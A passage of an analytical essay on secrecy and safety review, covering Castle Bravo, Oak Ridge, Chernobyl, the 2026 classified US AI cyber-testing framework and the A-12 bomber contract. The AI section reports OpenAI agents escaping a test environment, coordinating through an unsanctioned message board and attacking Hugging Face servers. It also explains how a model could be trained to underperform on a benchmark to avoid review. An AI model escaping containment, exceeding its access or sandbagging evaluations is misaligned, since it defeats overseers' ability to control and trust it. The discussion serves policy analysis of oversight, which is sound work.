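It isn't clear that open science would have done better. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes one of the first published papers on these reactions, which appeared on the day of the Bravo test. That paper's figure for one way of making tritium from lithium-7 was about seven times too low. Physicists had taken little interest in such measurements until 1953, probably in part because few had a source of the right neutrons. Yet by July 1954 Los Alamos had produced a new estimate, mostly from existing measurements. Someone who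 questioned the assumption about lithium-7 a year earlier might have found at least a hint of the problem.

Fallout from the Bravo test reached several inhabited atolls within hours, and about 665 islanders received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, dispute the usual explanation, which blames an unexpectedly large explosion. Los Alamos had calculated that the yield could be as high as 15 megatons and had sent that figure to the test's scientific leaders on 18 February. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance based on an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

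Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have contaminated the atolls even if the yield had been as expected. Union, a 7-megaton test in the same series, produced a cloud that rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide within ten minutes. The Bravo device also stood on a coral reef, which put more heavy particles into its cloud. If they are right, correcting the lithium error would have done little for the islanders, who were harmed by a mistake in the planning for fallout. Both historians worked for institutions with an interest in how the test is judged, Los Alamos and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, but their conclusion reflects poorly on the people who planned it.

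An earlier warning about fallout came in 1948, when an explosion of only 18 kilotons at Eniwetok Atoll left traces of radioactivity on Kwajalein, 423 miles away. The military ran that test series out of public view, and afterwards burned buildings and destroyed evidence that might have revealed the yields. Kunkle and Ristvet write that this secrecy set a precedent that harmed all later tests in the Pacific. In 1952 a 10.4-megaton test called Mike left surprisingly little detectable contamination. The planners had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll before Mike, but did not evacuate Rongelap before Bravo.

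Secrecy also confused people about where it was safe to be. The United States had closed off a Danger Area around the test sites, about 335 miles by 150, to stop people on foreign ships and aircraft from learning the yields, but many people assumed that it marked where fallout might land. For radiation, the planners used a separate wedge-shaped zone that stretched 500 miles from the explosion and changed direction with the wind.

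After the test, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly blamed a shift in the wind. The forecast had been close to the actual winds, and the military's weather officers said so in messages to the commission and their commander. Anyone who had heard only Strauss's account would have tried to improve the forecasts, but the larger problem was that even a correctly forecast wind could carry fallout to the islands.

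### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Secrecy did more direct harm at the wartime uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described a visit there by Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos. Segrè saw workers moving large containers of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium in the same way, and they said they would.

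The Army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons down, which makes them much better at splitting uranium-235. In a solution, a far smaller quantity can therefore start a chain reaction. The reaction wouldn't explode like an atomic bomb, but its radiation could kill people nearby.

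Groups at Los Alamos worked out how much material the plant could safely keep together, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. The plant could reduce the danger simply by keeping containers apart and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. But the Army did not want to tell the workers how the process worked. Oppenheimer had told Feynman to reply that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the Army told them. Feynman argued that people could not reliably follow rules without understanding the reason for them, and the Army gave way.

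Feynman was a gifted storyteller speaking thirty years later, so he may have embellished the details. But embellishment is unlikely to account for his main point, which is that physicists in the same programme already understood the hazard and compartmentalisation had kept that knowledge from the people in danger. Compartmentalisation may still suit a factory, but only if somebody tells the workers about lethal hazards.

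### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

The Soviet RBMK was a large power reactor that used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. Its operators controlled it with rods that absorb neutrons. In an emergency they could press a button to drive the rods into the core and stop the chain reaction.

Because of a serious flaw in the control rods, pressing the shutdown button could, under some conditions, increase the reactor's power at first. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started to move down, this graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there could speed up before the absorbing part arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

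Steam made the danger worse. As water in the core boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, which could speed up the reaction and boil more water.

Much of the evidence about what Soviet engineers knew is in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the safety advisers of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Engineers usually call it INSAG-7, after the advisory group. It includes the findings of a Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, which traced the warnings back more than ten years:

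- **1975.** An accident at the Leningrad plant released radioactivity. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel.
- **1976.** A group set up by the ministry understood that the reactor's design was to blame. The Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear laboratory, called for an additional, faster emergency system. Nobody built one before 1986.
- **1983.** Engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4, found by experiment that the rods could speed up the reaction.
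- **1984.** The chief designer's organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could raise fully. It never imposed the limit.

The people running the other RBMK plants did not learn the true cause of the Leningrad accident. Secrecy had not cut them off completely, since they received the 1984 notice, but it seems nobody explained why the limit mattered. The IAEA's advisers write that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

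Chernobyl's operators had to keep enough absorbing material in the core to equal at least 15 control rods, and to shut the reactor down if it fell to that level. They thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that with fewer rods in the core, steam had a stronger effect on the reaction and the emergency shutdown system might speed the reaction up instead of stopping it. Research after the accident found that with the equivalent of only seven rods, pressing the emergency shutdown button would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. The operators also could not easily check the rod equivalent, because the computer that calculated it was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

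In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps. They had raised too many control rods and were running the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat, though the test plan required 700. When an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

The exact sequence of events at Chernobyl remains in dispute. The IAEA's advisers think the control rods were probably decisive, and that the coolant pumps, which were slowing down, may have helped to start the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected the claim about the pumps in a reply printed by Nuclear Engineering International. Dyatlov was responsible for the test and had a motive to blame the design, but the Soviet commission agreed with him on the main issue, that the design had made the disaster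 possible.

At an international meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and largely repeated it in their first report. But the Soviet experts had handed over data on the reactor, and some foreign analysts could not reproduce the surge in their calculations, so they looked for another cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts first admitted the effect in 1987.

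Outsiders with incomplete data worked out within about a year what Soviet engineers had known since 1983. This is good evidence for outside review, though they had the advantage of knowing that a reactor had exploded.

The IAEA's advisers concluded in 1992 that an independent review would surely have found the design faults. That is probably true, but engineers had already found the worst of them, and the programme lacked a regulator strong enough to insist on repairs. The advisers blamed poor communication, weak regulation and pressure to produce electricity, though they still held the operators responsible for changing the test as they went along. Soviet engineers also had poor computers and never calculated how bad the result could be. Secrecy was therefore one cause among several, but it removed a source of pressure for repairs. If the operators had known that their emergency button might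 raise the reactor's power instead of shutting it down, they would have had a strong reason to demand new rods.

The designers could act quickly when they had to. Less than six weeks after the accident, they announced measures that included keeping the rods 1.2 metres inside the core and raising the minimum number of rods from 15 to 30.

### When secrecy makes people safer

Secrecy can keep dangerous knowledge from people who would use it. In May 1940 the American physicist Louis Turner asked Szilard whether to publish a letter he had written to a journal, describing how to make what we now call plutonium for use in a bomb. Szilard saw that chemists could separate the new material from uranium, which would avoid the enormous cost of enrichment, and asked Turner to wait. Ord thinks publication would have pushed other countries towards plutonium bombs. That harm would have outweighed the benefit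 of any correction from a reviewer. The same concern is a reason to classify tests of AI models if the questions would help someone build a weapon.

Secrecy can also preserve an enemy's mistakes, such as the German one about graphite, and in a race to build a weapon it should do so. British scientists had made the same mistake but corrected it after the Americans told them.

Keeping dangers secret from other countries makes much less sense when an accident could spread. A country gains nothing from a neighbour's ignorance if the neighbour's reactor can contaminate them both, or if its bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Governments can often separate safety knowledge from knowledge of how to build weapons. The Soviet Union could have warned every reactor operator about the danger from the control rods without telling anybody how to build a bomb.

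Secrecy around a rival's programme can also create a danger. By 1943 American physicists knew so little about the German programme that they feared Germany had been running reactors for years and might poison Allied food with radioactive material. Some of them began theoretical work on radioactive poisons of their own, identifying which materials would be easiest to make and most harmful inside the body. They stopped only when further study suggested that the Germans were unlikely to attempt such an attack.

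A different kind of secrecy protects people who report faults. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation, in which pilots and air traffic controllers describe mistakes and near misses. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports, and the regulator generally does not punish people for accidental violations that they report promptly. People who expect public blame have good reason to keep quiet, so hiding their names probably brings hazards to light. After Chernobyl, by contrast, Soviet officials publicly blamed the operators and kept quiet about the faulty control rods.

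### Red teams and second teams

Ord proposes two ways to check a safety calculation when secrecy rules out ordinary peer review. One is a red team, which would look for the strongest arguments against going ahead. In 1942 it might have argued that the atmosphere could ignite, or that even a tiny remaining chance of ignition was too great. The other is a separate team of scientists, who would study the same problem independently to see whether they reached the same answer for the same reasons.

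Both would have given people in 1942 better grounds to trust the answer, though they would not have changed it. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in such a calculation should be below 1%, and cites Castle Bravo as a reason to doubt that the physicists had reached that standard. The second team would have been hard to staff, because there were few fusion experts and Bethe was already working on the problem.

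A second team would have helped with Bravo only if it had questioned the common view of lithium-7. The United States already had another weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, which was testing its own device in the same series, but this did not prevent the error. A red team would have had a better chance of catching the error, because its job would have been to ask what would happen if each assumption were wrong. It would also have needed to examine the fallout plans, since according to Kunkle and Ristvet, even a perfect prediction of the yield would have left the islanders in danger.

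In September 1952, before the Mike test, Bravo's planners met oceanographers from the Scripps Institution and soil experts from Harvard to ask whether the explosion could cause an undersea landslide and a tsunami. The experts judged the risk too small to change the test but advised precautions, and no tsunami followed. This was a sensible review inside a secret programme, but the planners had to think of tsunamis before they could invite an oceanographer. Published research can reach people with the right knowledge whom nobody would have thought to ask, an advantage that neither a red team nor a second team can fully replace.

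Neither team was necessary at Oak Ridge, where Segrè recognised the danger by walking through the plant and asking a question. Regular visits by people who understood the material and were allowed to tell the workers what they found would have been cheaper and more useful than another set of calculations.

A red team would have helped the RBMK programme least, because Soviet engineers had already studied the Leningrad accident, measured the flaw in the control rods and proposed several repairs. Officials had ignored their reports, and a red team would only have added another. Chernobyl's operators needed someone to explain the danger to them and a regulator that could keep the reactors shut down until the designers had fixed the rods.

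## Safety tests whose standards are secret

A government that tests a dangerous technology must decide how much of the test to publish. In a driving test, candidates know the rules of the road and how many mistakes they may make, but not the route. A government can withhold much more, including the pass mark, the procedure and the names of those who get the technology first.

The US government has kept all of these from the public in its testing of frontier AI models. The tests come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. They measure cyber capability, meaning how well a model can find weaknesses in software and use them to break into computers.

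### From benchmark to release

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of scoring them. The White House order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capability. The Pentagon was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes most of the government's public technical standards, only had to be available for consultation.

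The same process sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order doesn't define the term, so developers can't tell from the text whether their model is covered. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

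A developer building a powerful model can ask the government whether the model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and the public gets it after them. The developer and the government choose the partners together. Early access is meant to let organisations that run critical infrastructure use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers get it.

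After that, the developer can release the model regardless of what the tests found. The order rules out using this part to create compulsory licensing or permits, and developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this leaves gaps if major developers stay away, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a new target for theft.

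### The power outside the order

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a separate power to stop two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, and the company suspended access to both models worldwide. The bureau had never before used its export powers to control access to a model, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first for trusted partners whose names the government did not publish. The bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted.

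The tests are therefore officially voluntary, but every developer invited to take part has seen the government shut down a competitor's product in an afternoon. That probably influences their decision.

### A seven-page framework

Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the deadline of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the three submitted their edits jointly. On 4 August the White House went through the text with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish it. A White House official told Axios that the framework was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

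The public knows about the framework's contents from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the government's 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees would have limited access to it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), Nolan noted that this could restrict a company's own use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals for regulating AI had overlooked.

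The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan points out that this omits the Chinese models that most worry the US government, though Chinese developers were unlikely to have submitted them voluntarily. Smaller American labs fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text and details of its participants, terms and legal basis. It sued four agencies on 1 September. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so the case is only about the procedure.

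The White House science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). They revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied for all four agencies and withheld everything it had found, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records:

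| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information law, privileged advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a model early | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same law, commercial confidence |

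Some of these grounds look weak. The national security exemption protects classified information, yet an official had called the framework unclassified in August, though it may have been classified after that. The privilege for internal advice is also an odd fit for a finished document that officials had already shown to several companies.

The messages about trusted partners begin five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were choosing partners before they had settled the rules. The government says it picked the partners from confidential customer lists. If so, a hospital or bank that isn't already a customer of a leading lab may have little chance of being chosen.

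Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute. In October two senators, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds, urged the administration to adopt mandatory standards and independent testing, according to Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the framework has been published or that a court has ruled on the refusal.

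### What a secret test protects

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a realistic cyber benchmark contains working attacks. One task might require a model to break into a copy of a common program through a flaw that the program's maker hasn't repaired. Publishing the benchmark would reveal that flaw to criminals. It might also show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA knows about and which it finds difficult.

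If a test is published, a developer could also avoid review by training its model to get a low score. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold for review is 60 and a new model can do 70 of the tasks. The developer can train the model to fail 20 of those 70. It then scores 50 and escapes review, although it is just as good as before at attacks outside the test. An honest developer could cause the same problem by accident if it used the published tasks to teach the model what to refuse.

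These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but they apply less well to the threshold. A developer that knows the threshold is 60 can aim for 59, which is a real drawback. But a developer that doesn't know it can't tell whether to leave 30 days in its schedule for a review, and Axios reports that companies want to know early for this reason. If the threshold is secret, officials can also move it for one company without anyone else noticing.

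The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker. Nobody can break into a computer by learning how long a review lasts or which official signs it off. The names of trusted partners are more sensitive, because a thief could use them to work out where to look for an unreleased model, but the government could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming any.

### Mistakes in the standard

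The Federation of American Scientists mainly objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outside experts able to catch errors. If the benchmark omits a type of attack, a model that excels at it will score below the threshold, and the director will have no reason to doubt the result. The officials whom the director consults are unlikely to notice the omission if they rely on the same scores, just as repeating the Castle Bravo calculations would not have exposed the shared assumption about lithium.

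A benchmark that gives one agent one task at a time could easily miss the ability of agents to coordinate. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and gained access to servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) summarises an investigation of the attack by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The NSA may well test for this kind of coordination, but outside researchers can't check.

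OpenAI and the two groups published their findings about six weeks after the attack, so other developers could look for the same weaknesses in their own systems. Protect Democracy cites this as a reason to publish the framework. Its lawsuit gives it an interest in making that argument, but the comparison is fair. If the NSA found a similar problem in a secret review, the model's developer might hear about it, but its competitors might not.

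The NSA also has mixed motives. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it is unusually well qualified to judge a model's cyber skills. But it might want to use the model itself, or keep secret a flaw the model had found in foreign software. There is no evidence that either has happened in these reviews, but under the present rules outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

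A developer whose harmless model crossed the threshold would also find the result hard to challenge, because it would have to dispute the score without seeing the tasks. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but told PBS he was concerned about how vaguely it describes the NSA's decision.

### Assessors with clearances

The federation proposes to add outside reviewers without publishing the tests. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit organisations that work almost entirely for the government, and they already have secure buildings. The federation suggests four:

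- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses

The assessors would examine the evaluations, and federal officials with clearances would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform. The federation compares its plan to FedRAMP, the scheme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, but cloud companies can read FedRAMP's requirements in advance.

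The four centres don't take money from the AI companies whose models they would assess, which is an advantage, but they are much less independent of the NSA. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four, and the NSA itself sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Reviewers may hesitate to tell a sponsor that its benchmark is wrong. They would have more freedom to do so if they could also send their objections to the intelligence committees in Congress.

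The plan would also take time, which the federation considers manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The federation is right about the time needed to start. A new firm would have to wait for clearances and an accredited building, and several new frontier models would have come out by then. The centres could start almost at once, though they might lack the people who know the newest models best.

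The delay for each model depends on when the assessors work. If they work during the same 30 days as the NSA, the developer waits no longer. If they start when the NSA finishes and need another 30 days, the wait doubles to 60. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts of the order, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, counted the cut to 30 as a minor win for the industry. A 60-day wait would undo half of that cut. Because the tests are voluntary, developers might submit fewer models if the wait is longer.

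The assessors could avoid most of this delay by checking the benchmark before any model arrives and reviewing a sample of the NSA's decisions later. This would probably also do more good than checking every decision, because an error in the benchmark affects every model the NSA tests.

### The nuclear filter

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, has used secret knowledge in an AI safety measure that the public can read about. In 2024 it began working with Anthropic to find out whether the company's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The agency's experts knew which questions would be dangerous, but they could not freely explain why to engineers without clearances, because much of that knowledge is Restricted Data.

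Instead, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups. In August 2025 Anthropic published an account of how it had built the classifier, and reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. It was already using the classifier on real conversations with Claude.

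Readers of that account can learn who built the filter, what it is for and how it performed in tests, without learning the warning signs. Anthropic's engineers can also study the filter's mistakes and correct them. But outsiders can't check the agency's list. If its experts overlooked a route to a bomb, the filter will probably miss it too, and a test based on the same list won't reveal the gap. The accuracy figure comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in a good result.

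A cyber benchmark is harder to open up in this way. The basic physics of nuclear weapons has changed little in decades, while new software flaws appear every day. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for a detailed bomb design, but a hospital's security engineer and a criminal may ask a model almost the same question about a weak password system. The nuclear filter also needs only to recognise a dangerous conversation, whereas the NSA has to measure what a model can do.

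Even so, the NSA could publish a similar account of its benchmark, listing the types of attack the tasks cover and explaining how experts check the scoring, while keeping the tasks secret. If the list did not include attacks by hundreds of agents working together, a researcher who had read about the Hugging Face attack could tell the NSA what was missing.

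## Contract types and who pays when development fails

When a government hires a company to develop something new, the two sides agree on terms before anyone knows what the work will cost. The contract determines who pays the difference if the estimate is wrong. It also affects how soon the company's managers admit to trouble and how many tests they run.

### From requirement to acceptance

The A-12 Avenger II, a secret stealth bomber for the US Navy's aircraft carriers, went through the usual procurement steps. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) gives the dates. In 1984 the deputy defence secretary told the Navy to have a replacement for its A-6 bomber in service by 1994. That November two teams of companies won contracts to develop concepts, and in June 1986 both won further contracts to show that these would work. In January 1988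 the Navy chose McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to build eight aircraft for flight tests. Choosing a supplier had taken more than three years, and the Navy still had to test the aircraft before accepting any for service.

Major American weapons now take just over 12 years on average from programme start until the first units can use them, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The 43 programmes that have reached that point took 132 months on average, and 17 that have not reached it expect to take 149. The average is probably too low, because it leaves out six programmes with no new delivery date, and because eight others have postponed tests or production decisions without moving the delivery date to match.

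Some of the delay comes from requirements that officials fix before design begins. The new control system for GPS satellites had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. In 2019, GAO had found that the system's developers were not using feedback from its future operators and that the number of unsolved problems was growing.

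Programmes also lose time when they depend on technology that isn't ready. The Pentagon has a faster route, meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. The Army took seven years on this route just to identify the technologies critical to its XM30 infantry vehicle. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technologies, reached full production within five years.

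GAO recommends building a basic version that customers can use, then improving it and letting the requirements change along the way, as leading companies do. In November 2025 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for faster buying, but GAO notes that the department has struggled to carry out earlier reforms.

### Three ways to pay for an overrun

Suppose a government and a supplier expect a job to cost 100 and agree on a fee of 10. If it does cost 100, the government pays 110 under any of three common types of contract.

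Under a cost-reimbursement contract with a fixed fee, the government pays the allowed costs, whatever they come to, plus 10. Under a fixed-price contract it pays 110 and the supplier keeps or loses the difference. An incentive contract lies between the two, because both sides share any overrun or saving. If the government's share is 80% and the supplier's is 20%, the fee is

10 − 0.2 × (actual cost − 100).

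If the work costs 130, the overrun is 30 and the supplier's share is 6. The fee therefore falls from 10 to 4, and the government pays 134.

| Actual cost | Cost plus fixed fee | Incentive contract, 80/20 | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Government pays 100, supplier gains 10 | Government pays 102, supplier gains 12 | Government pays 110, supplier gains 20 |
| 100 | Government pays 110, supplier gains 10 | Government pays 110, supplier gains 10 | Government pays 110, supplier gains 10 |
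| 130 | Government pays 140, supplier gains 10 | Government pays 134, supplier gains 4 | Government pays 110, supplier loses 20 |

### What each contract rewards

A supplier that is paid its costs plus a fixed fee gains nothing by finishing cheaply. It can keep its engineers busy at the government's expense, and a record of high costs will help it argue for a higher estimate next time. Auditors can reject unreasonable costs, but it is hard to judge what is reasonable for a machine that nobody has built before.

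A fixed price gives the supplier a strong reason to save money, including on tests. Suppose a test costs 5. A supplier that drops it gains nothing under cost plus fixed fee, 1 under the incentive contract and the full 5 under a fixed price. A sensible supplier will still run any test that could save it from an expensive repair later. The tests most at risk are those for rare faults that would probably appear only after the government had accepted the product. One remedy is to pay for safety tests separately, at cost, so that the supplier saves nothing by dropping them, even if the rest of the contract has a fixed price.

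A supplier has least to lose by admitting problems under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. If it reports an overrun of 30, it still gets its fee of 10, although officials may cancel the programme. Under the incentive contract, the same overrun costs it 6. A fixed-price supplier loses 30 compared with the plan whether or not it reports the overrun, and a report may bring inspectors or cancellation. It therefore has reason to keep quiet while it still hopes to recover, and to blame the government and claim more money once it has given up that hope.

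The type of contract also affects how officials behave. When the government pays the costs, an overrun comes out of their budget, so they have good reason to check the accounts. Under a fixed price, they may decide that the overrun is the supplier's problem, but this is true only as long as the supplier can afford to finish.

### The A-12 contract

The A-12 contract was a fixed-price incentive contract, in which the government and the contractor share cost overruns up to a ceiling price. The target cost was $3.98 billion, and the target profit was 10% of that cost. The government would pay 60% of any overrun until the total price reached $4.78 billion, and nothing above that.

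On the scale of the worked example, this is a target cost of 100, a fee of 10 and a ceiling of 120. The price would reach the ceiling once the work cost about 117, and the two companies would pay every dollar of cost beyond that. At a cost of 130, they would together lose 10.

The Navy insisted on a fixed price for the A-12 to control weapons costs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down*. Industry and Pentagon officials told the magazine that the fixed price left no room for the unforeseen costs that always arise in developing cutting-edge technology.

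### Who knew about the overrun

Wayne Abba was a senior Pentagon cost analyst at the time. Abba (2026), in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, and the Inspector General's report together show how long the bad news took to come out:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst notes in a footnote that the contract could end about $200 million over the ceiling |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff draft a forecast of $500 million over the ceiling and a year's delay. The Navy secretary and the Pentagon's acquisition chief disagree, and the comptroller's office withdraws it |
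| Late March 1990 | Abba's office sees the data for the first time and estimates an overrun of at least $1 billion above the ceiling |
| 13 April 1990 | McDonnell Douglas tells the acquisition chief that costs will stay under the ceiling. General Dynamics admits to a possible $100–300 million above it |
| 26 April 1990 | Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tells Congress that the programme will continue |
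| 31 May 1990 | The Navy orders six more aircraft for $1.2 billion |
| 1 June 1990 | The companies announce a delay, an overrun they cannot absorb and a failure to meet parts of the specification |

By the summer of 1989, the programme office's manager and finance chief knew that recent work was costing far more than planned. Yet in January 1990 the manager strongly assured the Pentagon's reviewers that the contract would stay under its ceiling. According to Abba, an admiral suppressed the cost figures so that they would not distract a senior Navy official from approving the next stage.

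The companies knew at least some of it. They had run into serious technical problems at a design review in August 1989 and did not report how these would affect cost and schedule. Government auditors later found a McDonnell Douglas estimate, dated 5 April 1990, that put the contract over its ceiling. Eight days after that date, the company told the acquisition chief, John Betti, that the contract would not exceed the ceiling. The Department of Defense Inspector General did not determine when the companies first became aware of the overrun, because criminal investigators were examining that question.

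An honest estimate would have immediately reduced the companies' cash income. The government was paying 80% of their allowed costs as work progressed, and its rules required it to cut those payments if the expected total cost rose above the ceiling. McDonnell Douglas did not supply its higher estimates for the payment requests. Auditors found that the government had overpaid by $227 million, which the Navy later recovered. Chester Paul Beach, the lawyer who led the Navy's inquiry, noted that managers at both companies were under pressure to bring in cash and relied heavily on these payments.

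General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas also gave their shareholders conflicting accounts of the A-12. They had agreed to split profits and losses equally, but for the quarter that ended in June 1990, General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on the programme and McDonnell Douglas reported none. McDonnell Douglas was counting on savings it could not document and on claims against the government that it had not yet filed.

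### How secrecy weakened the outside check

Abba's office, run by Gaylord Christle, routinely examined the costs of large defence contracts and often found problems before the armed services reported them. The A-12 programme was so secret that the office could not examine it until 26 March 1990. One analyst concluded that same day that the contract was a disaster. Christle confirmed this by comparing the companies' monthly cost reports with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage. Copies of the A-12 reports had been going to the Pentagon every quarter, but Christle's staff had not been allowed to read them.

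Secrecy had kept the office out, which gave Betti a reason to discount its findings. He considered Christle "very knowledgeable" but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and preferred the assurances of the Navy and the companies. Cheney heard the billion-dollar estimate at a briefing on 5 April, but only as one risk among others. Twelve days later, Betti reported in writing that the A-12 had a cost and schedule risk, but left out the estimate.

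Security rules required government cost analysts who visited General Dynamics' Fort Worth plant in January 1990 to hand their notes to the company for review. The company lost one set and then concluded that it had contained nothing classified.

Secrecy was only part of the problem. The Navy's analyst and the comptroller's staff had access and gave warnings, but their superiors did not act. The inquiry found that the companies' cost-tracking systems worked well and that the analysts had read the trends correctly. With earlier access, Christle's office would have given a larger and better supported warning several months sooner, perhaps before the Navy and Betti had committed themselves to the optimistic figures. Abba admired Christle and later testified for the government against the companies, but the Inspector General's account agrees with his on the main events.

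### Who paid for the A-12

The Navy cancelled the A-12 contract on 7 January 1991, before any of the aircraft had flown. It had already spent almost $2.7 billion on the contract, according to GAO (1991). The programme office by then expected the contractors' costs to reach $7.5 billion, against a ceiling of $4.78 billion.

A week before the cancellation, the companies had claimed another $1.4 billion, arguing among other things that the Navy had failed to disclose facts vital to their work. Such a claim is hard to judge in a secret programme, where the buyer may well know things from other projects that it has not told the supplier.

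The government demanded $1.35 billion back for work the companies had not delivered, then agreed to wait because immediate repayment would have put them under extreme financial pressure. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that critics called this a bailout. The lawsuits reached the Supreme Court and ended in a settlement in 2014. The ceiling spared the government the cost of finishing the aircraft, but the Navy got no bomber, and the government could not promptly collect from two suppliers it also wanted to keep in business.

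Cancellation at least came before the Navy had a fleet of faulty aircraft. The Secretary of the Navy forced one admiral to retire and reassigned another, along with the programme manager. The programme manager stayed on the promotion list. Betti resigned, though Abba and Christle thought he had done more than any predecessor to make the Pentagon take costs seriously.

### Two crew capsules

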